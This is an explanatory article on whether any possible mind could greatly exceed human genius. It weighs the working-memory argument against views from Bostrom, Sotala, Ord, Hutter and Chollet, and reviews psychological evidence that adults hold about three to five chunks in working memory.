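# Whether Intelligence Has a Ceiling Near Human Genius, and the Argument from Working Memory

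## The ceiling claim and the argument against it

The ceiling claim is that no possible mind could be much more intelligent than the most capable humans. It covers machines and any creatures that might live elsewhere, so measuring people alone cannot settle it. Psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers debate the claim. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC puzzle tests, has argued that the most capable people are already close to the ceiling. Google DeepMind plans its safety work on the assumption that human ability is not a ceiling for AI.

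The working-memory argument is a common reply to the ceiling claim. A person can keep only a few things in mind at once. If this small working memory holds back human reasoning, and other minds need not share it, then a ceiling just above human genius would be an odd coincidence.

### Two pictures of the scale

In everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the dullest person one knows to someone like Einstein, with nothing beyond. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, describes how he would draw this scale as a line in his lectures and compare it with a second line. On the second line, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two side by side, and the line continues to the right.

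His reason is anatomical. The dullest human and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their brains differ only by small adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by far more. This is a fair point about brains, but similar design does not imply similar ability. Mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and they are far less intelligent than Einstein.

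Yudkowsky also describes a scale that he credits to Carl Shulman, who thought some academics had it in mind when they talked about enhanced humans. It places the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor and the "transhuman" at even intervals, with Einstein to the right of them all. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter expressed something like this view at the 2006 Singularity Summit. He looked at Yudkowsky's drawing and said Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky does not report Hofstadter's reasons.

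Yudkowsky admits that his own sense of what lies to the right of Einstein came from science fiction about planet-sized computers and galactic minds, and he calls this a "logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence". His picture therefore illustrates what the ceiling claim denies but is not evidence against it. His stronger argument is that the human brain is badly suited to the work it now does. Evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and it needs its full power to multiply two three-digit numbers without pencil and paper.

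### Working memory and the other terms

Multiplying 347 by 286 takes about a minute on paper. It is hard to do mentally, even though no single step is hard. The person has to remember each partial product (2,082, 27,760 and 69,400) while working out the next, then add all three, and people tend to forget them before they finish.

*Working memory* is the part of the mind that keeps a few items available while a person thinks with them. In adults, it can hold at most about three to five chunks. A *chunk* is a group of items already linked in long-term memory, so it takes up only one place. For example, a reader who knows the abbreviations NASA and BBC can hold the letters N, A, S, A, B, B, C in two places instead of seven.

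*Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. Psychologists measure it with tests such as matrix puzzles, in which figures in a grid change by unstated rules and the solver picks the missing one. People who do well on these puzzles also tend to do well on vocabulary and arithmetic tests. The *general factor*, or *g*, is the statistical factor that captures how scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Both measures compare people with each other and have no fixed maximum, so a high score alone cannot show how much more intelligence is possible.

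The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three kinds. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter on them for an online reading group, illustrates them with a baker, who can get better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

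- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, like a baker who finishes a wedding cake in ten minutes.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far outstrips that of any existing system. A well-run bakery with a thousand ordinary bakers is the everyday counterpart.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Its counterpart is the baker whose cakes the others could not make however long they tried.

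Someone who believes the ceiling claim can accept that a machine might think Einstein's thoughts in a thousandth of the time, or that a million copies of a good physicist would get through more physics than one. The claim most clearly rules out quality superintelligence, which is also the kind the working-memory argument addresses, since a larger working memory would change what a mind can grasp in a single step. The guide adds, following Bostrom, that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a fast enough mind might design a better one. But that assumes a better mind is possible, which is the point in dispute.

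### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the working-memory argument runs as follows:

1. A person can hold and relate only a few items at once.
2. This restraint holds back even the ablest reasoners.
3. Practice, notes and time do not remove the restraint.
4. The limit comes from features of human brains that other minds need not share.

*Conclusion:* a ceiling on all possible minds that lay just above human genius would be a coincidence, and the ceiling claim is therefore implausible.

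The argument against the ceiling claim is that a ceiling near human genius would be a coincidence. Suppose the level human thinkers reach depends on things like skull size and the energy a body can spare for its brain. The highest level any mind could reach presumably depends on physics and logic, which have no connection with primate anatomy. Two quantities with separate causes may still lie close together, but we would need a reason to expect it. This argument makes such a ceiling seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out. A defender of the ceiling claim can answer it by supplying the missing connection, for instance by showing that reasoning improves so little beyond four or five chunks in working memory that evolution stopped roughly where a good designer would have.

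The argument needs all four premises. If the limit on working memory did not hold back the best reasoners, it would be a nuisance with no bearing on how well anyone does physics. If practice, notes and time did remove the limit, there would be little case left against the universality thesis, the claim that a human with enough time and external memory (notes, diagrams and computers) can understand anything that any mind can understand. And if anything that thinks needed impractical amounts of resources to relate many items at once, machines would run into the same limit as people. Experiments can show a good deal about how many chunks adults hold in working memory and whether that number correlates with skill at reasoning. It is harder to establish that other minds need not share the limit, because experiments on people test only one kind of brain.

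### Versions in print

The published versions are looser than this and use different premises. Bostrom's comes closest to the numbered form. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, from AI Impacts, reprints his list of ten advantages digital minds would have over human ones. Under storage capacity, he writes that human working memory holds no more than four or five chunks. He adds that better hardware would make larger working memories possible, and that minds with them might "intuitively grasp complex relationships" that people can handle only through "plodding calculation".

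Bostrom says only that a larger working memory "might" bring the intuitive grasp he describes, and he gives no evidence for this in the passage. He also allows that people can get at the complex relationships by calculation, if clumsily, which is close to what a believer in the universality thesis would say. They disagree about whether slow and clumsy access counts as understanding. Bostrom also warns that comparing working memory directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading, so the gigabytes in an ordinary laptop do not settle the question.

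Luke Muehlhauser reaches the same conclusion without mentioning working memory at all. In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about AI, he writes that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence". Evolution happened to stop there, he thinks, because of things like the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that can pass through a primate's birth canal. He lists five ways in which a machine could do better:

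- Signals travel along human nerve fibres at 75 metres per second at most, and a machine can pass them about four million times more quickly.
- The brain cannot rapidly carry out any computation that needs more than a hundred steps in sequence.
- Skull size and metabolism restrict the number of neurons, while a machine could fill a building.
- People form beliefs and pursue goals in ways far from the best possible, and engineers could build a machine to come nearer.
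- People can barely inspect or edit their own ways of thinking, and a program can.

This is the fourth premise in a broad form, without the other three. It would survive if the evidence on working memory turned out to be weak. But a longer list of differences between brains and machines does not show that any of them keeps the best human thinkers from thinking better. Muehlhauser points to arithmetic, where machines far outperform people, and sees no reason in principle why general reasoning should be different. A defender of the ceiling claim would reply that arithmetic has exact procedures that take little computation, and a machine need only follow them quickly. It is an open question whether anything of the kind exists for reasoning in general.

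Kaj Sotala gives the most detailed version of the argument against a ceiling near human genius. His paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) begins with a serious opposing argument: the world is hard to predict, small measurement errors grow over time, and the number of possibilities to consider explodes, so beyond some point extra intelligence brings little benefit. Weather forecasting is the usual example. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that this doesn't mean humans are anywhere near them.

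He then looks at people who predict well. In the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Greece staying in the European Union until a given date. Tetlock scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gets 0.5. The best, called "superforecasters", scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants, and 0.07 at the end of the second. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

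The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causal factors and six changes of state, and he speculated that working memory limits them to this size. Superforecasters discuss many more than three factors, but they seem to combine them by feel. One of them correctly predicted that Saudi Arabia would not agree to cut oil production. He weighed the country's financial reserves against its need for social spending and the possible futility of trying to control prices, and reported that the question "felt no-ish, 80%". Sotala suggests that a machine could instead give each factor its own stream of attention, with a main stream that keeps track of the overall question, whereas a person researching one part has to take care not to lose sight of the rest. With a larger working memory, the machine might also build an explicit simulation, in which the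 factors affect one another according to rules that the machine could inspect and correct when the prediction failed.

Sotala concludes that even a small increase in the number of variables in a model may bring a considerable improvement. In an example from Klein, a professor predicted the course of Poland's move to a market economy fairly well from three factors: inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts could name only the first two and built no simulation.

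This probably supports the working-memory argument less than it first appears to. Klein's link between simulation size and working memory is a conjecture. The superforecasters had human working memories like everyone else in the contest, so their success suggests how much a person can gain by other means. A score of 0.07 also leaves little room for improvement on questions of that sort, so a better mind would have to show its advantage on harder or more distant ones. Sotala notes that human accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away. The argument from unpredictability already raised the question of whether a larger mind could do much better there, or whether the world is too unpredictable. Sotala himself calls the size of the advantage unclear.

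He also repeats the warning about RAM and gives a reason for it. Some psychologists think people differ in working memory because they differ in how well they tell relevant information from irrelevant. If so, adding RAM to a computer simulation of a brain would not enlarge its working memory, and the limit would depend more on how the brain is organised than on how much it can store. Other minds could still avoid this limit, but their designers would first have to find a better organisation.

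### Some room, a great deal of room, and no top at all

If all four premises are true, a mind without the human limit on working memory would reason better than the best humans do, but the premises don't establish how much better. A mind with room for eight chunks might outdo every living mathematician by a wide margin, or it might improve a little and then meet another limit, such as a shortage of data or the time that experiments take. The ceiling claim is only that no mind could be *much* more intelligent than the ablest people, so its defender can accept that a mind could be somewhat more intelligent. Refuting the claim requires evidence about how much each increase in capacity improves reasoning.

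Having no reason to expect a ceiling near human genius does not show that there is no ceiling at all. Neither Bostrom nor Muehlhauser claims that it does, and both write of limits set by physics. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) says he thinks no machine, however intelligent, will break the laws of physics or compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine is the idealised step-by-step computer that mathematicians use to define what is computable. Fox argues that the two restrictions amount to the same one, because as far as anyone knows a Turing machine could simulate any physical process, given enough time. At most, an intelligent machine could find faster ways to compute what was already computable, as quantum computers can when factoring large numbers. There is therefore a ceiling of some kind, but the same restrictions apply to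 people and do not indicate how far below it people are.

That distance matters a good deal for the risk from AI. If the ceiling claim were true, people might still lose control to machines that were faster and far more numerous, but an able person could eventually follow any machine's thoughts. OpenAI is preparing for the possibility that the claim is false. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman call for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that has the goals its makers intended, could be a danger if it were "vastly beyond our understanding". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each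 successive threshold of capability. In a message that NDTV Profit (2026) reprints, Altman added that the public would soon have to choose how large a lead in intelligence to let machines have, which he called "a very deep question". OpenAI's earlier post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a cap on how fast capability grows each year. A cap on the level itself makes sense only if machines could become much more intelligent than people. Altman and Brockman favour measuring capability by perplexity, which tracks how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. They give no figure for people on that scale, so a limit relative to people would still need some other way to compare machines with people.

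## What a ceiling on intelligence could mean

The ceiling claim covers every possible mind, but particular ways of building minds may have lower ceilings, and AI progress could stop at one of these even if better minds were possible. How far minds could surpass people also depends on how intelligence is measured, because only some measures have a maximum.

### Six places where progress could stop

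In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) studies what would happen if AI systems took over designing better AI systems. Their capabilities might rise very fast for a while, but Ord expects something to stop the rise, and he lists six kinds of ceiling at which it might level off. These differ a good deal in whether there is any reason to expect them near the human level.

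- **Limits of intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favoured its opponent, and might fail to predict a chaotic system. This is the only kind of limit that could make the ceiling claim true. People have already reached it on simple tasks, since no mind can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful ten-year-old. On harder tasks, the mere existence of a limit gives no clue to where people stand.
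- **Limits of intelligence per unit of resource.** The best possible design still needs matter and energy, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Sun gives off more than 10²⁵ times as much. This ceiling is therefore far above people unless extra energy adds almost nothing to intelligence.
- **Limits of the hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. Chips already work much faster than neurons, and nothing connects their limit to the brain's.
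- **Limits of the algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some method nobody has found yet. There is no obvious reason for that limit to lie just above human ability.
- **Limits of the training data.** Here there is a reason to expect a stop near the human level. Language models learn largely from what people have written, and Ord points out that this leaves out much that people cannot put into words. A model that only imitated its sources would have little to learn from once it matched the best of them. Developers can avoid the problem in games and mathematics, where a program can check each answer and the model can learn from its own attempts. Ord thinks performance may level off where no such check exists.
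- **Earlier limits.** Progress may stall because the first system in the series lacks something it needs to build a better one. If that system were about as capable as its human designers, the stall would leave it near the human level.

Only the last two ceilings have a real connection to human ability, and both concern how people build AI. If progress slowed near the human level, a shortage of data or a poor starting point could explain it as well as the ceiling claim could. Ord also warns against the opposite mistake. Rapid self-improvement might stop well short of the omniscient or perfectly rational machine that people often imagine it producing.

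### A measure with a maximum

Asking how close people are to the limits of intelligence itself requires a measure that applies to any mind at all. The best-known candidate comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes in an agent's actions and gives back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market, provided that a computer could simulate it. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

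$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over $E$, the set of all such environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The score is the agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

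This score cannot exceed 1, because an agent can earn at most 1 in any environment and the weights add up to no more than 1. The highest achievable score is lower. Suppose one environment permanently rewards any agent whose first move is "left" and gives nothing to the rest, and another does the same for "right". An agent cannot tell the two apart before its first move, so it cannot do well in both. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI is defined to follow the best policy, the one with the highest weighted average. At every step it considers all the environments that fit what it has observed so far and picks the action with the best expected reward across them. This calculation involves infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to find out which of them ever finish. So no computer can run AIXI, and real minds can get closer to the maximum but cannot reach it.

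### Hutter's chess example

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses board games to explain what a ceiling on intelligence implies. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, the ceiling would be low. A child can learn the best strategy, which never loses, and a faster computer could not improve on it.

Chess has a best strategy as well. A player could find it by listing every possible move, every reply and so on to the end of every game, marking each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and working backwards, assuming each side always picks its best option. In practice the list is far too long. Hutter remarks that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess has around 10⁴⁴ legal positions and Go around 10¹⁷⁰, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So chess skill has a limit, but players can keep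 improving for a very long time. Knowing in 1900 that a perfect strategy existed would not have helped anyone estimate how far the world champion was from it.

How far a player seems from the top also depends on the scale. Hutter imagines a scale on which perfect play scores 1 and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. The gains soon become tiny. But the formula 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, ranks all players in the same order and turns those three scores into 10, 100 and 1,000, on a scale with no upper limit. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, because a player who scores a thousandth more is only slightly better.

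Whether gains near the top look small or large depends partly on the scale used. Ord compares two measures of an AI system's reliability: the percentage of tasks it gets right, and how long it works on average before making a mistake. A system that improves from 99% to 99.9% has gained less than one percentage point, but it now fails once in a thousand tasks instead of once in a hundred. If it reached 100%, the second measure would be infinite, even though the system might still be unable to do anything harder than the tasks in the test. The Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results, uses the logarithm of a player's strength, so a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in odds. Hutter allows that among nearly perfect agents a minute advantage might decide which of them survives, much as a split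 second decides a race.

Hutter leaves open where people stand on the Legg-Hutter scale. Behaviour that seemed irrational has often turned out to be rational once observers understood the person's goals. So people may already be close to the best possible at achieving their goals. Hutter doubts this but says he "cannot rule it out". If it were true, machines with enormous computing power, but with senses and limbs comparable to ours, would be more intelligent than people but still comprehensible. People could record what the machines did and follow it in slow motion.

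His doubt comes from comparing animals. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and people are more intelligent than dogs, and he knows of no good argument that the series should end with people. This has the same weakness as the argument from coincidence. It removes a reason to expect a ceiling near human intelligence, but we can't tell from three animals how far the series continues.

### Chollet's ball

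François Chollet has given a positive reason to think the ceiling is near. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knows at the start and how much experience it gets. By this definition, a chess program that has played millions of games against itself may be very skilled but not very intelligent.

In March 2026 he argued from this definition, in a series of posts on X quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, further improvement hardly matters. He accepted that even smart people are not quite at the bound, and that machines will have greater speed, perfect recall and unlimited working memory. But he counts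 those abilities as separate from intelligence and thinks people can get most of them from tools.

Efficiency of this kind has a best possible value. Suppose a learner must discover which of 1,024 equally likely rules governs a puzzle, and each example can rule out half of those remaining. It needs ten examples to be sure, however clever it is. A learner that needs twelve has almost no room to improve, while one that needs 500 has plenty. The programmer Alex Towell takes the ideal for learning in general to be Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering every computable explanation of the data and giving more weight to shorter ones. AIXI makes its predictions this way.

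Chollet is right that efficiency has a bound, but his posts give no measurement of whether people are nearer to twelve examples or to 500. In his 2019 paper, he said there was no a priori reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. That is compatible with his posts only if evidence appeared in between. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, suggests some on Chollet's behalf: people did better than AI systems on Chollet's ARC puzzles after seeing far less data. Later systems have closed that gap in scores. Even while the gap lasted, it showed only that people learned more efficiently than the AI systems of the time, which might have been very inefficient.

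Other definitions have a maximum for similar reasons. In an interview for Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London describes superintelligence as flawless skill at picking out the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable, a standard no mind could exceed. Zenil puts all humans below this standard by definition, so the definition cannot be used to measure how far below it they are.

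Chollet's conclusion also doesn't establish the ceiling claim, because two equally efficient learners can differ enormously in what they can do if one has had a thousand times as much experience or can work with far more of it at once. Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, regardless of how much experience a mind needed to reach it. People could therefore be close to Chollet's bound while machines far outperformed them in almost everything. To get from the ratio to the ceiling claim, Chollet has to rely mostly on his additional point about tools.

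### No free lunch

Towell himself objects that the ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that all methods of learning and search do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

There are sixteen strings of four binary digits. Suppose a learner sees the first three digits of one and has to guess the fourth. After 111, guessing another 1 seems sensible, but the sixteen strings include both 1111 and 1110, so the guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of every other opening, so any strategy, including always expecting the pattern to break, is right for exactly half the strings.

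Towell infers that the human mind suits some problems and not others. A small working memory forces people to simplify, which works well for problems with few parts, such as following the relationships in a small group or planning the steps in making a tool. It works badly when many parts affect one another at once. The general idea is plausible, but Towell puts the capacity limit at about seven items, well above the three to five chunks adults can hold, and gives no evidence that the problems our ancestors faced also had about seven parts.

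The usual reply to arguments from this theorem is that the real world is not a uniform mix of all possible problems. Most long strings of digits have no pattern, but the world has regularities, such as day following night and dropped objects falling. A learner that expects regularities does better in such a world than one that does not. The Legg-Hutter measure reflects this by giving simpler environments more weight, and with those weights some agents score higher than others. The theorem therefore does not rule out a general optimum. It guarantees that people would do badly at some conceivable problems, but those problems might never come up.

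Towell's objection requires problems that do come up and that people handle badly. His best example is predicting a protein's shape, which depends on how hundreds or thousands of chemical units interact. Biologists worked on this for decades with supercomputers and had limited success before AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned to predict most shapes accurately. Chollet could answer that AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures, so it shows great skill rather than efficient learning, and that people built it. Both answers seem fair, but neither restores the ceiling claim, because a different kind of system can still find a pattern that people, though excellent learners, cannot see without a machine.

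Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks there may be many such patterns. He calls them "cloud laws", meaning regularities that a machine could use but that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. If they are common, he says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computing tools can come close to what AI can do in science. His main example is human language, which AI models learned to produce although linguists never managed to write down all its rules. This example is weaker than the protein case because people use language well without being able to state its rules, so it shows a limit only on what they can explain.

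Smith also suggests that people may be close to the best possible at drawing conclusions from scarce data and at forming judgements, but far from it at mathematics. Talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but his advice on where to have lunch would probably sound like that of any fairly smart person. An AI might overtake Tao at mathematics and never give much better lunch advice than a thoughtful friend. If so, the ceiling would be near for some tasks and distant for others, and it would be hard to define a single ceiling on intelligence.

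### Whether there is a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, understand general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. But they deny that anyone can turn it into one number without arbitrary choices. A researcher would have to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, and combine the scores. Another researcher could make equally reasonable choices and get a very different ranking.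 IQ tests do not solve this problem, because even if high scores accompany wider abilities in people, they need not do so in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that does some things far better than any person and makes mistakes that hardly anyone would make.

The Legg-Hutter formula gives one number without requiring anyone to choose weights by hand, but someone must still choose a programming language. The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on that language, so changing the language changes the weights and can change the ranking. The formula also gives the most weight to the simplest environments, which are not the ones people care most about.

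Two other recent pieces question the scale. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) ask whether humans are general and consider "artificial general intelligence" a flawed concept for describing where AI is going. If people are specialists, "human level" is a profile of strengths and weaknesses more than a point on a scale. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay in Notes from the Circus, objects to statements such as Sam Altman's that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to make and run it. Such a formula makes sense only if equal steps along the scale are equal amounts of intelligence, an assumption the essay says nobody has justified.

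These criticisms count against the ceiling claim at least as much as against talk of superintelligence. Someone who says no mind could be much more intelligent than Einstein is also comparing minds on a scale. If that comparison is meaningless, the ceiling claim is neither true nor false.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity but deny that much follows from this. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligence, they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people still far outdo chimpanzees. They argue that a similar gap could open between machines and people, even if the machines had limits and weaknesses.

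The argument holds up because some comparisons do not depend on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose one mind scores 9, 2 and 7 on three tasks and another scores 5 on each. Which is more intelligent depends on how much the second task matters. But if the first mind scores 9, 8 and 9, it is ahead under any weighting. Bostrom's definition is close to this second case, since it requires a mind to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest and does not require a total score across domains. The ceiling claim can take the same form: no possible mind could be far ahead of the most capable people across nearly all domains.

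In that form the claim is clear, but it is also easier to defend. A machine that far surpassed every mathematician but gave only ordinary advice on everyday matters would not refute it if everyday judgement made up a large enough share of the domains. The chimpanzee comparison helps little here, because the wide gap below humans cannot show that there is room for another above them.

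## How much a person can hold in mind at once

The working-memory argument begins with the premise that a person can hold and relate only a few items at once. Holding items is different from relating them. A shopper can remember eggs, rice and soap without connecting them, but has to relate sizes and prices to decide whether one large box of soap is better value than two small ones. Psychologists test the two abilities with different experiments, and the evidence on holding is stronger.

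### Where the number seven came from

Popular accounts often put the limit at seven items. The number comes from a 1955 lecture by the American psychologist George Miller. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compared experiments on two abilities and found limits near seven for both.

In experiments on absolute judgment, a person learns a label for each of several stimuli and then identifies them one at a time. Listeners who labeled tones with numbers never confused them when there were only two or three, but often made mistakes when there were five or more. No matter how many tones they heard, they could sort them into only about six classes without error. Listeners could tell apart about five levels of loudness, and tasters could tell apart about four levels of saltiness. In experiments on memory span, a person hears a list and repeats it, and most people can repeat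 about seven items.

Miller called it a "fundamental mistake" to think that both results had the same cause, and he supported this with arithmetic. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. A short English word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10. If the amount of information limited memory span, as it seems to limit absolute judgment, someone who can repeat seven digits should be able to repeat only two or three such words. People actually manage about five. Memory span therefore depends mainly on the number of items and very little on the information in each. Miller named these items chunks, and admitted that psychologists were "not very definite" about what makes something a chunk. At the end of the paper, he wrote that he suspected all the sevens were "only a pernicious,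 Pythagorean coincidence".

People also misread the number by counting each digit as a separate chunk. Someone who repeats seven digits may have grouped some of them and so held fewer than seven chunks in mind. In an extreme example from Miller's paper, his colleague Sidney Smith learned to convert short runs of 0s and 1s into single larger numbers as he heard them, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. He was remembering far fewer groups than digits, so counting the digits would greatly overstate his working memory. To find the capacity limit, an experimenter has to stop people from making groups, or at least know which groups they made.

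### Four chunks without rehearsal or grouping

Someone who has just heard a phone number can remember it by repeating it silently, which psychologists call rehearsal, and by breaking it into groups. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan (2000) reviewed experiments in which people had little chance to do either. He concluded that adults can hold about four chunks on average, and that the average falls between three and five in a wide variety of tasks.

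Researchers can easily prevent rehearsal by having people say "the, the, the" aloud while they listen to a list. If every list uses the same few letters or short words, people also have trouble forming helpful associations, because each item has already appeared in many other lists. Cowan found nine studies of this kind, which gave 17 estimates of how many items people remembered. All but one were between three and five. The exception was 2.4, which Cowan could not explain, since a nearly identical test in the same study had given 3.4.

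Another way to measure the limit is to show people more than they have time to process. George Sperling flashed twelve letters on a screen, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People who tried to report all twelve managed about four. In other trials, a tone after the flash indicated which row to report. If the tone came immediately, people could report most of the row, whichever row it was, so nearly the whole display must have been available to them for a moment. If it came a second later, they could report only about 1.3 letters from the row, equivalent to about four from the whole display. By then a large but very brief visual memory had faded, leaving about as many letters as people could report without the tone.

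One possible objection is that people forget some letters while writing down the others. Steven Luck and Edward Vogel avoided this by asking for a single answer. They showed people up to twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second and then, after a short pause, showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed. People almost always noticed a change among three squares, did slightly worse with four, and did much worse with more. In a related test with bars, people remembered the size, colour, tilt and gap of each bar as easily as just one of those features. Luck and Vogel inferred that the limit applies to whole objects. It is less certain that extra features make an object no harder to remember. Hardman and Cowan (2014), in *Remembering Complex Objects in Visual Working Memory*, call this a "longstanding debate".

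Cowan's own experiment distracted people with a computer game, in which they had to find rhyming pictures while ignoring a voice reading out digits. Every so often the game stopped, and they had to report the last list they had heard. Adults got an average of 3.5 digits in the right position, compared with 5.4 when they had been listening. The average for ignored lists stayed about the same however long the list was, which suggests that people weren't secretly listening. If they had been, they should have remembered more digits from longer lists, as they did when Cowan asked them to listen.

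People remember about the same small number of items when the material is hard to put into words. Jones and colleagues showed people 4, 7 or 10 dots one after another in different places, then asked them to point to the places in order. By Cowan's calculation, people got 3.5, 3.8 and 3.2 places right, respectively. They forgot very little during delays of up to 30 seconds, which counts against the theory that memories fade within seconds unless people rehearse them.

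The weakest part of Cowan's case is his choice of which experiments to count. He excluded any in which people might have grouped items or reused the same storage space, but most of the studies he kept had not checked directly for grouping. His main evidence that he had chosen well was that the results agreed. He also had to explain a few estimates below three. People who saw Chinese character parts that have no familiar spoken names remembered only 2.7 of them, and Cowan speculated that some looked too much alike.

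The agreement between the experiments is still hard to dismiss, because they used letters, colours, spoken digits and dots, and prevented grouping in different ways. In later experiments that also controlled the size of the chunks, people learned some words in pairs, then studied lists while repeating "the". They remembered about three units whether each unit was a single word or a learned pair. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan still gave a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

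Some psychologists think seven may be closer to the truth. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes an exchange between Cowan and Juan Pascual-Leone, who argued that a person needs attention for the procedures a task requires as well as for the facts. Counting both would bring the total close to seven. Cowan replied that Pascual-Leone's tasks gave people enough time to rehearse and group items. The two totals conflict less than they appear to, because part of the dispute is about what to count. Either total would satisfy the premise, since seven is also small.

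### Slots, a shared resource or interference

Psychologists also disagree about why people can hold so few items. Suppose someone glances at eight squares of different colours and then has to recall the colour of one.

- On the *slot* account, working memory has a fixed number of places, perhaps four. The person knows four of the colours well and has no information about the rest. If the question is about one of those, the answer is a guess.
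- On the *resource* account, the person divides a limited supply of something, such as attention or the activity of nerve cells, among all eight squares. Each gets a small share, so the person may remember that a square was greenish but not which green.
- On the *interference* account, the items disturb one another, especially if they are alike. The person may remember that there was a green square but confuse its position with that of the blue one.

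The kinds of mistake people make can help to separate these accounts. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word chosen at random. He distinguished memory for the words themselves from memory for bindings, the temporary links that tie each word to its place in the list. Someone who had completely lost a word and was guessing would often choose a word that had not been in the list, while someone who remembered the words but had lost the links would choose another word from the list.

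People made more mistakes with longer lists, and most of the additional mistakes came from confusing the right word with another from the list. They very rarely chose a word from outside it. Oberauer analysed the answers with two mathematical models, one that treated a memory as either present or absent and one that allowed it to vary in strength. In both models, longer lists weakened memory for the links but not for the words.

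This result counts against the simplest slot account, in which every word beyond the fourth is lost. It fits interference well, since the words were competing for their places in the list. But a slot account could also explain it if each slot holds a link between a word and its place, and a resource account could explain it if those links share a limited resource. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people lose than of the cause.

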